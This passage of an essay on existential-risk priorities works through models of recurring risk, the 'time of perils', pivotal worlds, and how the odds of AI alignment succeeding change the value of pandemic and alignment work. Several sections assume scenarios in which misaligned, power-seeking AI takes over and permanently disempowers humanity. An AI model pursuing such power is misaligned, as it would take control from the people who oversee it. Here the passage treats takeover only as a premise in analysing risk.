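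value of the future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

The future is worth only four centuries like the present one if existential risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Surviving is worth v for this century, plus v × (1 − r) ÷ r for all the later ones, because humanity is then in the same position as before. The two add up to v ÷ r.
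3. The project is therefore worth f × r × v ÷ r, which is f × v.

The risk cancels out, so halving a 20 per cent risk and halving a 2 per cent risk are each worth half a century of human life. Harris gives the intuition in *Summary*, a short account of the paper. If the risk is high, humanity probably has a short future, so there is less to save, while halving a low risk removes very little risk.

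Even a project that made this century perfectly safe would be worth only v. That is a lot, since billions of people will live in this century, but it is far less than the astronomical value some philosophers attach to survival.

The result looks worse for pessimists if a project removes a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by one point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2 per cent, but only 0.05v if it is 20 per cent. In the survival formula, one point of AI risk was worth the same whether that risk was 20 or 90 per cent. Here the value falls because a high risk this century implies an equally high risk in every later one. People who stress the danger to humanity to attract money for reducing existential risk may therefore be weakening their own case.

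### A second danger that keeps returning

*High risk, low reward* uses a single figure for total risk. The following calculation, which is not Thorstad's, keeps his assumptions but splits that total into two independent dangers.

Suppose a pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in each century, and nothing else threatens it. Removing the pandemic risk for this century is worth v. Now add a 10 per cent risk from AI in every century. Humanity survives each century with probability 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1 per cent, so the total risk is 10.9 per cent and surviving this century is worth v ÷ 0.109, or about 9.2v. Removing the pandemic risk for this century raises the chance of surviving it to 90 per cent, a gain of 0.9 percentage points, which is worth 0.009 × 9.2v, or about 0.083v.

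| Risk from AI | Rise in the chance of surviving this century | Value of surviving it | Value of removing this century's pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 point | 100v | v |
| 10%, this century only | 0.9 points | 100v | 0.9v |
| 10% in every century | 0.9 points | 9.2v | 0.083v |

A single 10 per cent risk reduces the pandemic project's value by a tenth, as the survival formula predicts, but the same risk repeated every century divides it by twelve. Most of that loss comes from the later centuries, because the reductions multiply. Humanity has an 82 per cent chance of lasting twenty centuries with the pandemic risk alone, but about a 10 per cent chance with both risks. Chang's two diseases shortened the average life in the same way.

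The fall is so steep partly because the pandemic risk is small compared with the AI risk. Making this century entirely safe is worth v, and removing one danger is worth a share of v roughly proportional to that danger's size. Removing the AI risk for this century would be worth 0.91v. If both risks were 10 per cent, removing either would be worth 0.47v, so the second danger would only halve the value of work on the first.

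Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives a similar formula for dangers that never strike in the same century. Under that formula, removing the pandemic risk in this example is worth 0.091v. Thorstad applies the formula to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what the world would gain from spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that the programme would cut the risk of a biological extinction by 1 per cent in relative terms, and that without such an extinction Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years.

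On one of the three estimates of the biological risk, between 0.005 and 0.014 per cent a century, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If humanity also faces a total existential risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme reduces the biological risk only in this century, the cost rises again, to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

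The estimate of the biological risk matters just as much. Another of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates puts it at 0.5 to 2 per cent a century, which makes the cost $250 to $1,000 per year of life, even after both corrections. That is still more than bed nets cost, but many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so they should be willing to pay it.

### Risk per century and risk over all time

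Thorstad also objects that standard calculations confuse the risk in one century with cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a long period. His example is Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. The claim assumes that avoiding the catastrophe secures a billion years on Earth.

But a billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. The "small" reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, and most of those centuries are too far off for anyone alive now to reduce their risk.

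Under the Simple Model, the risks of later centuries greatly reduce Bostrom's figure. If a billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a hundred years, there are a billion lives per century. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, surviving this one is worth five billion lives. Reducing this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point then saves 50 lives in expectation, compared with Bostrom's hundred million.

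Bostrom's arithmetic is correct if humanity will be almost perfectly safe once it gets through the present danger. So the disagreement is about how dangerous later centuries will be.

### Futures that grow and protection that lasts

The assumption that every century is equally valuable may be too pessimistic, since later centuries could have more people with better lives. Thorstad tries several patterns of growth in value, and the table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the Nth century from now is worth v, N × v, N² × v or N³ × v.

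| Growth in value | Risk 20% a century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth makes survival more valuable at every level of risk, but it also means that a high risk takes away more value, because the best centuries come last and humanity will probably never reach them if it faces a 20 per cent risk every century.

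Cubic growth could happen if people settled space in all directions at a constant speed. Christian Tarsney modelled this case, assuming that settlers would spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and compared spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on global health. In Thorstad's account of the model, preventing extinction does more good if the later risk is below about 1.3 per cent a century. Thorstad thinks each new colony would need about a thousand years to fill up before sending out more ships. With that delay, the risk must be below about 0.15 per cent a century.

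The value of a century could also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women eventually have an average of 1.66 children. In that case, only twenty to thirty billion more people would ever live, even without a catastrophe. This lowers the value of survival, but it also makes dangers in the distant future less important, because few people would be alive to face them.

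A project might instead protect more than one century. In the Simple Model, removing all existential risk for N centuries is worth N × v. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth five ninths of v, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45v. Permanent protection against one danger is worth little if another remains. In the two-risk example, permanently removing the pandemic risk would have infinite value if there were no other risk, but is worth only 0.83v when AI poses a 10 per cent risk in every century.

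### The time of perils

The main reply to Thorstad is that existential risk will not stay high. *The Precipice* describes the next few centuries as a test humanity must pass, because its power has outgrown its wisdom. The astronomer Carl Sagan had earlier called such a period the **time of perils**, a name now used for the hypothesis that existential risk is high today but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

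Thorstad adds this to his model. The risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and s in every century afterwards. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v × (1 − s) ÷ s.

The first term is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is never more than f × v. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, and it can be very large. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if that risk is 20 per cent.

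| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

For surviving this century to be very valuable, the period of high risk must therefore be short and the later risk very low. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead after that, should put great effort into surviving until Monday. If the same daily risk lasts all year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

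The time of perils also limits how much one danger reduces the value of work on another. Suppose that the 1 per cent pandemic risk and the 10 per cent AI risk apply only to this century, and that the total risk then falls to 0.01 per cent. Removing the pandemic risk is worth 100v without the AI risk and 90v with it, so the AI risk again cuts the value by a tenth. If both dangers last for five centuries, the AI risk cuts the value by 41 per cent, which is the chance of an AI catastrophe over the whole period.

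Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far, and he examines three arguments for thinking it will:

- **Wisdom.** Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad grants that a united world would have more reason to prevent extinction than any single country has. But for a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, unity would multiply that reason by only twenty, and for the two largest countries, with over 15 per cent each, by less than seven.
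- **Wealth.** In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people gain less from extra consumption as they grow richer and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and existential risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments. He objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, while the dangers that worry pessimists most come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could send them towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they do not do now.
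- **Space.** Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A hostile AI or a determined group of bioterrorists could probably reach Mars too.

These are good reasons not to expect a two-hundredfold fall in risk, but they don't support the alternative, that the risk stays at 20 per cent forever. At that rate, humanity would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting another 5,000 years. Anyone who puts the chance at even 1 in 1,000 must think the risk may fall.

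The EA Forum essay *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* gives a different reason for doubt. It notes that the measurable effects of global health programmes fade within years or decades, and predicts that the effect of preventing an extinction would fade quickly too. The comparison is weak because humanity cannot recover from extinction as a country can from a badly run health programme. The benefit of survival would fade only if another catastrophe followed, or if someone else would have prevented the first one anyway.

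### What the AI version of the reply requires

Thorstad sets aside one argument for the time of perils, which is that advanced AI could end it. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, takes up this version. It holds that misaligned AI is the main danger now and that aligned AI would remove the others, leading to an immensely valuable future. Bernard finds that a strong form of the argument may need 18 premises:

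| Part of the argument | Premises |
|---|---|
| Risk is high now | 1. People will be able to build AI that plans strategically, at a price they can afford. 2. They will have strong incentives to use it. 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. Someone will deploy misaligned AI that seeks power. 5. Some of it will permanently disempower humanity. 6. Other risks matter, but will not certainly end humanity before aligned AI arrives. |
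| Aligned AI makes risk very low | 7. It can solve the other existential risks. 8. It also removes the risk from misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. No bad actors ever control AI that obeys its users. 11. No unknown dangers remain. |
| The future is large and good | 12. Aligned AI produces a great deal of value. 13. The lives of humans and their descendants are good. 14. Animals' lives are not too bad. 15. Digital minds matter morally, and their lives are not too bad. 16. Humanity does not meet aliens. |
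| Morality gives that future great weight | 17. The value of a world is the sum of the values in it. 18. Future lives count for almost as much as present ones. |

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had an even chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 0.00038 per cent chance of being right. With a 75 per cent chance for each, it would have a 0.56 per cent chance. Bernard warns readers not to take these numbers seriously. Some premises may be unnecessary, and many are likely to be true together, since an AI that could prevent pandemics could probably also stop a hostile AI. He still thinks a low probability is reasonable.

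The pandemic donor needs the argument to show only that risk will later fall, which depends mainly on premises 7 to 11. Risk might also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. She is not trying to show that existential risk matters more than everything else, and her grant would do no less good if aligned AI turned out to be easy to build.

She doesn't have to think the fall in risk is likely, either. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that total risk drops to 0.01 per cent after this century, and a 90 per cent chance that both dangers continue for ever. Removing this century's pandemic risk is then worth about 9v, over a hundred times the 0.083v of the purely pessimistic case. The AI risk now lowers the project's value by about 17 per cent instead of 92 per cent. If the chance of a safe future is only 1 per cent, the AI risk lowers the project's value by half.

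Nearly all the value now comes from the safe future, however unlikely it is. Bernard accepts that this follows from maximising expected value, but notes that some people will not want to base their decisions on small probabilities of vast benefits. That worry is stronger when the chance is one in a million than when it is one in ten.

Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* examines how far such conclusions depend on the assumptions. It combines different patterns of risk and growth into 20 scenarios, and finds that preventing extinction has vast value only in some of them. The value is finite in all 20, even if the universe lasts for ever. Rethink Priorities takes this to mean that a scenario with a minuscule probability won't outweigh all the others, as one with infinite value would. A scenario with a large enough finite value can still outweigh the others, as in the example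 of the 10 per cent chance.

One of the patterns has several perilous periods, separated by long stretches of safety. Rethink Priorities considers this more plausible than a single time of perils because it is more general. A few later perilous periods reduce the value of surviving this century much less than a danger that returns every century would. If humanity will face one more such period and has an 80 per cent chance of surviving it, the value of surviving this century falls by about a fifth. Ten such periods, each with the same chance of survival, would cut the value to about a ninth.

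The report also finds that a project's value depends heavily on how long its effects last. Making the effects last longer has diminishing returns, so it does the most good for projects whose effects would otherwise end soon. A project can have great value only if its effects last a relatively long time, which the report says may be implausible.

### Choosing between risks

Like the undetectable asteroid, later dangers can change how a pandemic grant compares with malaria nets, but they don't necessarily change how that grant compares with an AI grant. In the two-risk example, removing this century's AI risk is worth 0.91v and removing its pandemic risk is worth 0.083v, a ratio of 11. If the time of perils ends with this century, the values are 990v and 90v, and the ratio is still 11. The break-even rule based on odds therefore also works for recurring risks, as long as each project affects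 only this century.

The ranking can change when one project's effects last longer. If both dangers recur forever, permanently removing the pandemic risk is worth 0.83v, almost as much as removing the AI risk for a single century. If both projects are permanent, the AI project is worth 110 times as much as the pandemic project, because it removes the main reason humanity's future would be short.

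Later dangers also change how extinction compares with disasters from which humanity would recover. Alexandrie and Eden make this comparison with their long-term value ratio. Suppose a plague cuts the world's population by a quarter for one century, after which the population recovers completely. In the Simple Model, the plague's ratio equals the risk per century. If governments have already balanced their spending as Alexandrie and Eden assume, then at a risk of 0.1 per cent the donor's next dollar does a thousandth as much good against the plague as against extinction. At a risk of 20 per cent it does a fifth as much, because the damaged century is a much larger part of the future that humanity can expect.

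Some work might make the safe future more likely, which is the second kind of benefit in the formula from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). For the donor who sees a 10 per cent chance of safety after this century, raising that chance to 11 per cent is worth about 89v, roughly ten times the value of removing this century's pandemic risk. If aligned AI would end the time of perils, alignment research has this further advantage over pandemic work, as does anything else that would permanently lower the risk.

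## Should each risk be judged by the worlds in which averting it matters?

In the calculations so far, survival has had the same value whichever catastrophe humanity escapes. Philip Trammell (2018) questions that assumption in *Which World Gets Saved*. A grant to prevent nuclear war makes a difference only if a war would otherwise have happened, and a world heading for such a war may be unusually prone to violence. The donor should therefore ask how good the future will be if humanity has narrowly avoided this particular danger. That future may be worse than average, and its value may differ from one danger to another.

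A possible world is **pivotal** for a piece of work if the work makes the difference between catastrophe and survival there. Human character has no influence on whether an asteroid is heading for Earth, so the pivotal worlds for asteroid defence are typical ones. The pivotal worlds for preventing nuclear war may be atypical, because human character can affect whether a war starts.

Trammell compares two hypotheses about human psychology. Under the first, which he associates with Steven Pinker, violence keeps declining until it disappears. Under the second, some anger and impulsiveness will always remain and keep causing wars and mass torture. If the future would be very good under the first hypothesis and very bad under the second, a war that ended humanity would mostly prevent bad futures. Someone who believed this might support asteroid defence but oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative,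 an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

In general, the value of preventing a catastrophe is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of

(probability of the hypothesis) × (chance of the catastrophe if it is true) × (value of the future if it is true).

Suppose the peaceful hypothesis has an 80 per cent chance of being true and would make the future worth 100 units, while the violent one has a 20 per cent chance and would make it worth −50. (All these figures are invented.) The average future is worth 70, and so is the average future that asteroid defence would save. But suppose a war has a 1 per cent chance of ending a peaceful world and a 20 per cent chance of ending a violent one. Then five sixths of the worlds it would end are violent, so the futures it would destroy are worth −25 on average.

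The argument holds even if the violent future is better than extinction. If that future were worth 20 units instead of −50, the average future would be worth 84 and the average future lost to war about 33. Removing a percentage point of asteroid risk would then do two and a half times as much good as removing a point of war risk.

Some kinds of work save an even less typical set of worlds. In reply to a reader, Trammell gives the extreme case of bunkers full of canned beans, which save humanity only after bombs have destroyed most of the world. Efforts to widen people's moral concern, by contrast, reduce the risk of war only if they make people kinder, so the worlds they save are disproportionately good.

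### Doubts about the argument

One reader noted that nuclear war could easily start by accident, which would reveal little about how violent people are. Trammell agreed that much of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work should prevent accidents too, so that work might not differ much from asteroid defence. In the example with a violent future worth −50, suppose accidents are common enough that the chance of war is 5 per cent in a peaceful world and 10 per cent in a violent one. Then only a third of the worlds that war would end are violent, and the average value of the lost futures rises from −25 to 50.

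Another reader objected that violence isn't a fixed trait. People's behaviour depends on circumstances and culture, and they may learn to change it a great deal in the coming centuries, so a war this century would be weak evidence about the distant future. The reader compared relying too heavily on Trammell's reasoning to letting a child keep a gun because any accident would prove that the child had always been reckless. Trammell accepted this as a good argument against his example, but he still thought that the value of the future could depend on which danger humanity had escaped, perhaps because of technology rather than psychology.

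A third reader guessed that the value of the long-term future depends mostly on very broad facts, such as the tendency of agents to seek what makes them happier. If so, the future will be about equally valuable whichever catastrophe people prevent, and "reduce existential risk" remains a good rule. Trammell found this plausible but thought someone would have to do the analysis before relying on it.

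Lukas Gloor commented in 2022 that he often used this kind of reasoning to compare projects but wasn't sure it had ever given him a useful conclusion. The invented example shows why, because a different guess about the causes of war was enough to turn a harmful project into a good one, and nobody has the evidence to choose confidently between such guesses.

If the donor decides to work against war, her decision is some evidence that people like her exist and will restrain violent people in future. Trammell also asks, without settling the question, whether this evidence should count in the project's favour. It does under evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it would be evidence for, but not under causal decision theory, which considers only what the act would bring about.

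The reasoning may be more useful for deciding how to address a risk than for deciding whether to address it. One reader considered a programme against bioterrorism. If the programme prevents an extinction, somebody was willing and able to kill everyone, and such people might try again with another technology. In that world, measures that would stop them whatever weapon they chose might be a better use of funds than measures aimed at one biological technique.

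### The solved-alignment argument

The friend who called the pandemic grant wasted can use the idea of a pivotal world to make a more careful case:

1. If misaligned AI destroys everything, preventing a pandemic beforehand will have gained nothing that lasts.
2. Pandemic work therefore pays off only in worlds where alignment succeeds.
3. The donor doesn't know whether she lives in such a world, but her grant matters only if she does.
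4. She should therefore picture a solved-alignment world and ask what it needs.

David Manheim raised a similar idea in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025) on the EA Forum. One could argue, he wrote, that if powerful AI is easy to build and hard to make safe, humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, so people should concentrate on worlds where a good outcome is plausible. He asked how far the case for improving the future, rather than securing survival, depends on this kind of reasoning. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, answered that his own case rests on expected value, which weights every world by its probability.

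The same premise can also be used to argue for the opposite conclusion. Bernard sets out an argument that human civilisation will have limited or even strongly negative value unless people build aligned AI, so work on existential risk, particularly the risk from AI, is worth much more than work on any other cause. Neither this conclusion nor the friend's follows from the premise alone, because the premise concerns what success in alignment is worth to other projects, not how much an AI grant or a pandemic grant would change.

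Step 2 also leaves out the worlds in which nobody builds advanced AI. Ord's figures imply a 50 per cent chance of such a world this century, and a 40 per cent chance that people build AI more intelligent than humanity and keep control of the future. Pandemic work can help in both, so a donor who considered only solved-alignment worlds would overlook more than half of the futures in which her grant could matter. Someone who is nearly sure that advanced AI is coming can ignore this correction, and the rest of this section leaves it out for simplicity.

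The argument then comes down to a short formula:

value of the grant = *d* × *A* × *F*,

where *d* is the cut in pandemic risk, *A* is the chance that alignment succeeds, and *F* is the value of the future if it does. It is the survival formula again, with *A* in place of 1 − p₂. If the future is worth 100 units and the grant removes one percentage point of pandemic risk, the results are:

| Chance that alignment succeeds | Value of the grant | Loss compared with a world without AI risk | Advantage in cost-effectiveness that would make up for it |
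|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 0.1 | 90% | 10 times |

The discount is large by the standards of this subject only in the last row. A factor of two is small beside the other uncertainties, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of the biological risk differ by a factor of about a hundred. Even a factor of ten is at the low end of the gap that 80,000 Hours sees between the best people in a field and the median. So the friend's argument makes much practical difference only for someone who thinks alignment will very probably fail.

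### Mistakes in using the formula

When the donor pictures a world where alignment is solved, she is in effect setting *A* at 100 per cent. This is harmless while she works out what such a world would need, but she must use the real probability when she compares her grant with work that also does good in other worlds. In Tremlett's symposium, Christopher Clay argued that if AI safety is bound to fail, the money should go to global health instead. Manheim replied that health programmes would lose value too, because the people they saved wouldn't live for long, and Clay changed his mind.

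Manheim said he would need to work through an example to make the point properly. Suppose a malaria net saves a child who would then live for another 60 years, or for only 10 if AI kills everyone a decade from now. At a 90 per cent chance of successful alignment, the net provides 55 years of life on average, which is 92 per cent of its value if alignment were certain. The pandemic grant keeps almost the same share, 90 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance, the net keeps 58 per cent of its value and the grant 50. At 10 per cent, the net keeps 25 per cent and the grant 10. Manheim is therefore right that AI risk reduces the value of nets too, but Clay's first thought was partly right for someone deeply pessimistic about alignment. At a 10 per cent chance of success, the grant would have to look more than two and a half times as good as nets inside the solved-alignment world to be the better choice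 overall.

One can also apply the discount twice, as John does in an example in the symposium. He assumes a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a best possible future 1,000 times as good as the one humanity would get by default. He calculates that preventing extinction would multiply the expected value of the world by 10, and that securing the best future, after allowing for the chance of extinction, would multiply it by 100. But the expected value he starts from already allows for that chance. If the default future is worth 1 unit, the starting value is 0.1. Preventing extinction raises it to 1, a tenfold increase, and securing the best future raises it to 0.1 × 1,000, or 100, a thousandfold increase. John concludes that work on extinction must be 10 times as tractable to be the better choice, but on his assumptions it must be over 100 times as tractable. He calls the numbers arbitrary,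 but the mistake would be just as easy to make with serious estimates.

A published forecast can lead to the same mistake. If a forecaster puts the chance that a pandemic will end humanity at 3 per cent, that number already excludes the worlds in which AI ends humanity first. Multiplying it by the full *A* would apply part of the discount twice.

The chance of successful alignment also shouldn't affect how a donor ranks work on two other risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Like the undetectable asteroid, the AI risk lowers the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion.

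She should, however, check whether the other dangers are equally likely whether alignment succeeds or fails. Suppose success and failure are equally likely, and the pandemic risk is 2 per cent in both cases. The war risk is 1 per cent if alignment succeeds and 5 per cent if it fails, perhaps because rivalry between governments makes both war and careless AI development more likely. War is then more likely than the pandemic overall, at 3 per cent, but preventing it raises humanity's chance of survival by only half a percentage point, compared with 1 point for preventing the pandemic, because most of the worlds saved from war are lost to AI anyway.

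A correlation can also make the discount smaller. If AI improves very fast, researchers have little time to solve alignment, but terrorists also have little time to design pathogens with AI's help before a much more capable system takes control. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With slow progress, alignment has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and the pandemic risk is 3 per cent. With fast progress, the figures are 10 per cent and 1 per cent. The averages are 50 per cent and 2 per cent, so the formula gives a gain of 1 percentage point from removing the pandemic risk. The true gain is 1.4 points, because the pandemic risk is highest in the worlds where alignment is most likely to succeed. The discount is therefore 30 per cent instead of 50. This correlation is the reverse of Ord's guess that most risks rise and fall together, and there is little evidence for either.

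### Catastrophes that change the odds of alignment

The formula holds *A* fixed, but a war or a pandemic could change it. In the earlier example of a great-power war, alignment had a 55 per cent chance of succeeding in peacetime and a 30 per cent chance during a war. Preventing a war that had a 20 per cent chance of happening would therefore add 5 percentage points to alignment's chance of success, even if humanity would have recovered completely from the war. Judging peace work only by its value in worlds where alignment succeeds would miss this benefit.

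A collapse could also come after people had solved alignment. If the survivors lost advanced AI and had to develop it again, they might have to solve alignment again too. If their chance of success, *A*, were the same as the first time, preventing the collapse would save a fraction 1 − *A* of the future. Pessimists should put this fraction high, but they should also think humanity is less likely to solve alignment the first time. Multiplying the chance of solving it the first time by the fraction saved gives *A* × (1 − *A*), which is 9 per cent when *A* is either 90 or 10 per cent, and 25 per cent when *A* is 50 per cent. People who are unsure about alignment should therefore value protection against this kind of disaster most.

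The second attempt might go better or worse than the first. Survivors could lose much of what researchers had learned, since digital records decay without maintenance and few people have practical experience of the work. But in an online discussion of such reruns, Putz thinks survivors would probably realise early that the previous civilisation had built something like artificial general intelligence. Governments would then treat the technology very differently, which might make the problem easier.

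One reader of Trammell's essay recalled a related idea from the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggested that if civilisation would recover quickly, it might be better for a violent civilisation to destroy itself before it acquired technology that could make whole species extinct. If so, preventing a collapse could do harm in the long run. That is a poor reason to withhold money from peace work, because a collapse would certainly kill a great many people, while its effect on a later attempt at alignment is a guess.

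### What if a future lost to AI still has some value?

Step 1 of the argument treats everything after an AI takeover as worthless. But a takeover would leave a powerful AI in control of the world, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would leave a planet without people or AI. If *M* is the value of a future under misaligned AI compared with that empty planet, the formula becomes

value of the grant = *d* × [*A* × *F* + (1 − *A*) × *M*].

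With *F* at 100 and *d* at one percentage point, the grant is worth:

| Chance that alignment succeeds | *M* = 0 | *M* = 20 | *M* = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.08 |

An optimist about alignment can ignore *M*, but for a pessimist it may matter more than anything else in the calculation. If alignment has a 10 per cent chance of success, a modestly good AI future nearly triples the long-term value of pandemic work, and a modestly bad one makes that work harmful.

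Opinions about *M* differ widely. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that a utilitarian should value the satisfaction of preferences, whether or not they resemble human ones, and that AI systems would probably satisfy their own with or without alignment work. On that view, *M* could be close to *F*. The argument depends on those systems having lives that can go well or badly. In Tremlett's symposium, Manheim thought the most likely default was a takeover by AI without any experiences, and Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubted that our AI successors would matter morally.

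What people do beforehand could also affect *M*. The philosopher Will MacAskill mentions work to make the future that misaligned AI produces somewhat better, even if the AI kills everyone. He says almost nobody is interested in this. Such work helps only if alignment fails, so a donor who considered only solved-alignment worlds would dismiss it without asking what it might achieve or cost.

If a biological catastrophe killed all humans, another species capable of advanced technology might also evolve. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not, though not more than 90 per cent likely. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen finds it plausible that evolution would be very unlikely to repeat the kind of culture that made human technology possible. This disagreement matters as much to the pandemic grant as the one about AI. A 60 per cent chance of successors whose future would be as good as ours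 would reduce the grant's long-term value by 60 per cent, which is more than a 50 per cent risk from AI would.

### Pivotal worlds for alignment research

The friend's reasoning also applies to alignment research. In a comment on Trammell's essay, Gloor wrote that such research matters most in worlds where alignment is neither too hard nor too easy. These are the "affectable worlds" from the debate about alignment by default.

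The example below divides the possibilities into easy worlds, where alignment succeeds regardless, hopeless worlds, where it fails regardless, and worlds in between, where it has a 50% chance of success. A research programme raises that chance by 10 percentage points. The last two columns show how much the programme and the removal of one percentage point of pandemic risk would each increase the overall chance of survival. They leave out the small reduction in the value of alignment work due to pandemic risk.

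| Easy | In between | Hopeless | AI risk | Gain from the alignment programme | Gain from removing one point of pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 7.5% | 0.5 points | 0.93 points |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 points |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 92.5% | 0.5 points | 0.08 points |

Two people can both put the AI risk at 50 per cent and still disagree about alignment research. One thinks it is useless because the outcome is already settled one way or the other, while the other thinks it is ten times as good as the pandemic project. The optimist in the top row and the pessimist in the bottom row agree about what the research would achieve, but the optimist should prefer the pandemic project and the pessimist the alignment programme. This is because pandemic work is worth twelve times as much on the optimist's view of AI as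 on the pessimist's.

In the symposium, John used this reasoning to make a case against alignment work. The argument is that alignment is either easy or hopeless, and working on it is pointless either way. He added that the work does make sense if alignment is somewhere in between, so the argument persuades only people who think that is unlikely.

It is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that. Suppose, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, that nobody knows even roughly how difficult the problem is. The total effort required could be anything from a thousandth to a thousand times the effort made so far, with every order of magnitude equally likely. That range contains about 20 doublings, so the next doubling has about a 5 per cent chance of solving the problem, and the next tenfold increase has about a 17 per cent chance. These chances matter only if the effort comes before someone builds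 dangerous AI, but they are much larger than they would be if nearly all the probability lay at the extremes.

Whether a world is hopeless also depends on what people try. Colbourn puts the chance that superintelligent AI would kill us at about 90 per cent and points out that nobody has shown it can be controlled, even in theory. He therefore supports a global halt to frontier AI development. A halt could save some of the worlds in which research would fail, so its pivotal worlds differ from those of research. John himself thinks people can do a lot to make AI safer, through governance if nothing else, and says he spends most of his time on it.

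As with pandemics, the donor must not treat the pivotal world as the actual one. She may design an alignment project for a world where alignment is moderately difficult, but if she gives that world a 5 per cent chance, the project is worth a twentieth of what it would achieve there. Picturing that world in detail can still improve the project. Gloor noted that in these worlds some people would build misaligned AI if nobody intervened, so research may do more good when combined with efforts to make developers take safety seriously and to put cautious teams in the lead.

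### When people become more optimistic about alignment

*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes an AI safety researcher who had become fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he told people this, they asked whether he was more than 99 per cent sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the remaining 1 per cent. The essay accepts that a 1 per cent chance of something so important is still important, but argues that people ought to notice when their top priority has become "arguably 100x less important".

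The break-even rule gives almost exactly that figure for someone whose estimate of the AI risk falls from 50 to 1 per cent. The odds fall from 1 to 1/99, so if neither problem's tractability changes, alignment work becomes 99 times less valuable relative to pandemic work, since it does a fiftieth as much good as before while pandemic work does almost twice as much.

The advice to keep working for the remaining 1 per cent shows that alignment research still does some good, but not that it does more good than the alternatives. If the AI risk is 1 per cent and the pandemic risk is Ord's 1 in 30, the ratio of the odds is about 3.4 in favour of pandemic work. To do as much good, an extra dollar spent on alignment would have to remove a share of the AI risk at least 3.4 times as large as the share of the pandemic risk it would otherwise remove. The researcher's friends didn't ask whether it would,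 though it may, particularly if it funds someone who has spent years learning to do alignment research.

A commenter on the essay replied that alignment by default is a minority opinion and that nobody knows how hard the problem is. The essay's author agreed that even someone who privately feels more than 99 per cent sure should be considerably less certain after taking other people's views into account. If the researcher gives equal weight to his own estimate of 1 per cent and his colleagues' estimate of 50 per cent, he puts the AI risk at about 25 per cent. He should then consider alignment work, relative to pandemic work, about a third as valuable as someone who says 50 per cent does, rather than 1/99 as valuable.

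Some people who give great weight to the long-term future seem to have changed their priorities. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift away from AI takeover and towards the danger that a few humans will gain extreme power. One reason its author heard for the shift was that alignment now looks more promising than some had expected.

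## Would aligned AI remove the other risks?

The friend who dismissed the pandemic grant could also argue that aligned AI would make the work unnecessary. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. If people built one that did what they intended, it might stop pandemics, prevent wars and deflect asteroids. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, assumes that an aligned superintelligence would pose no existential risk itself and could eliminate all the others. If so, pandemic work reduces risk only until such a system arrives.

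### The share of the risk that still counts

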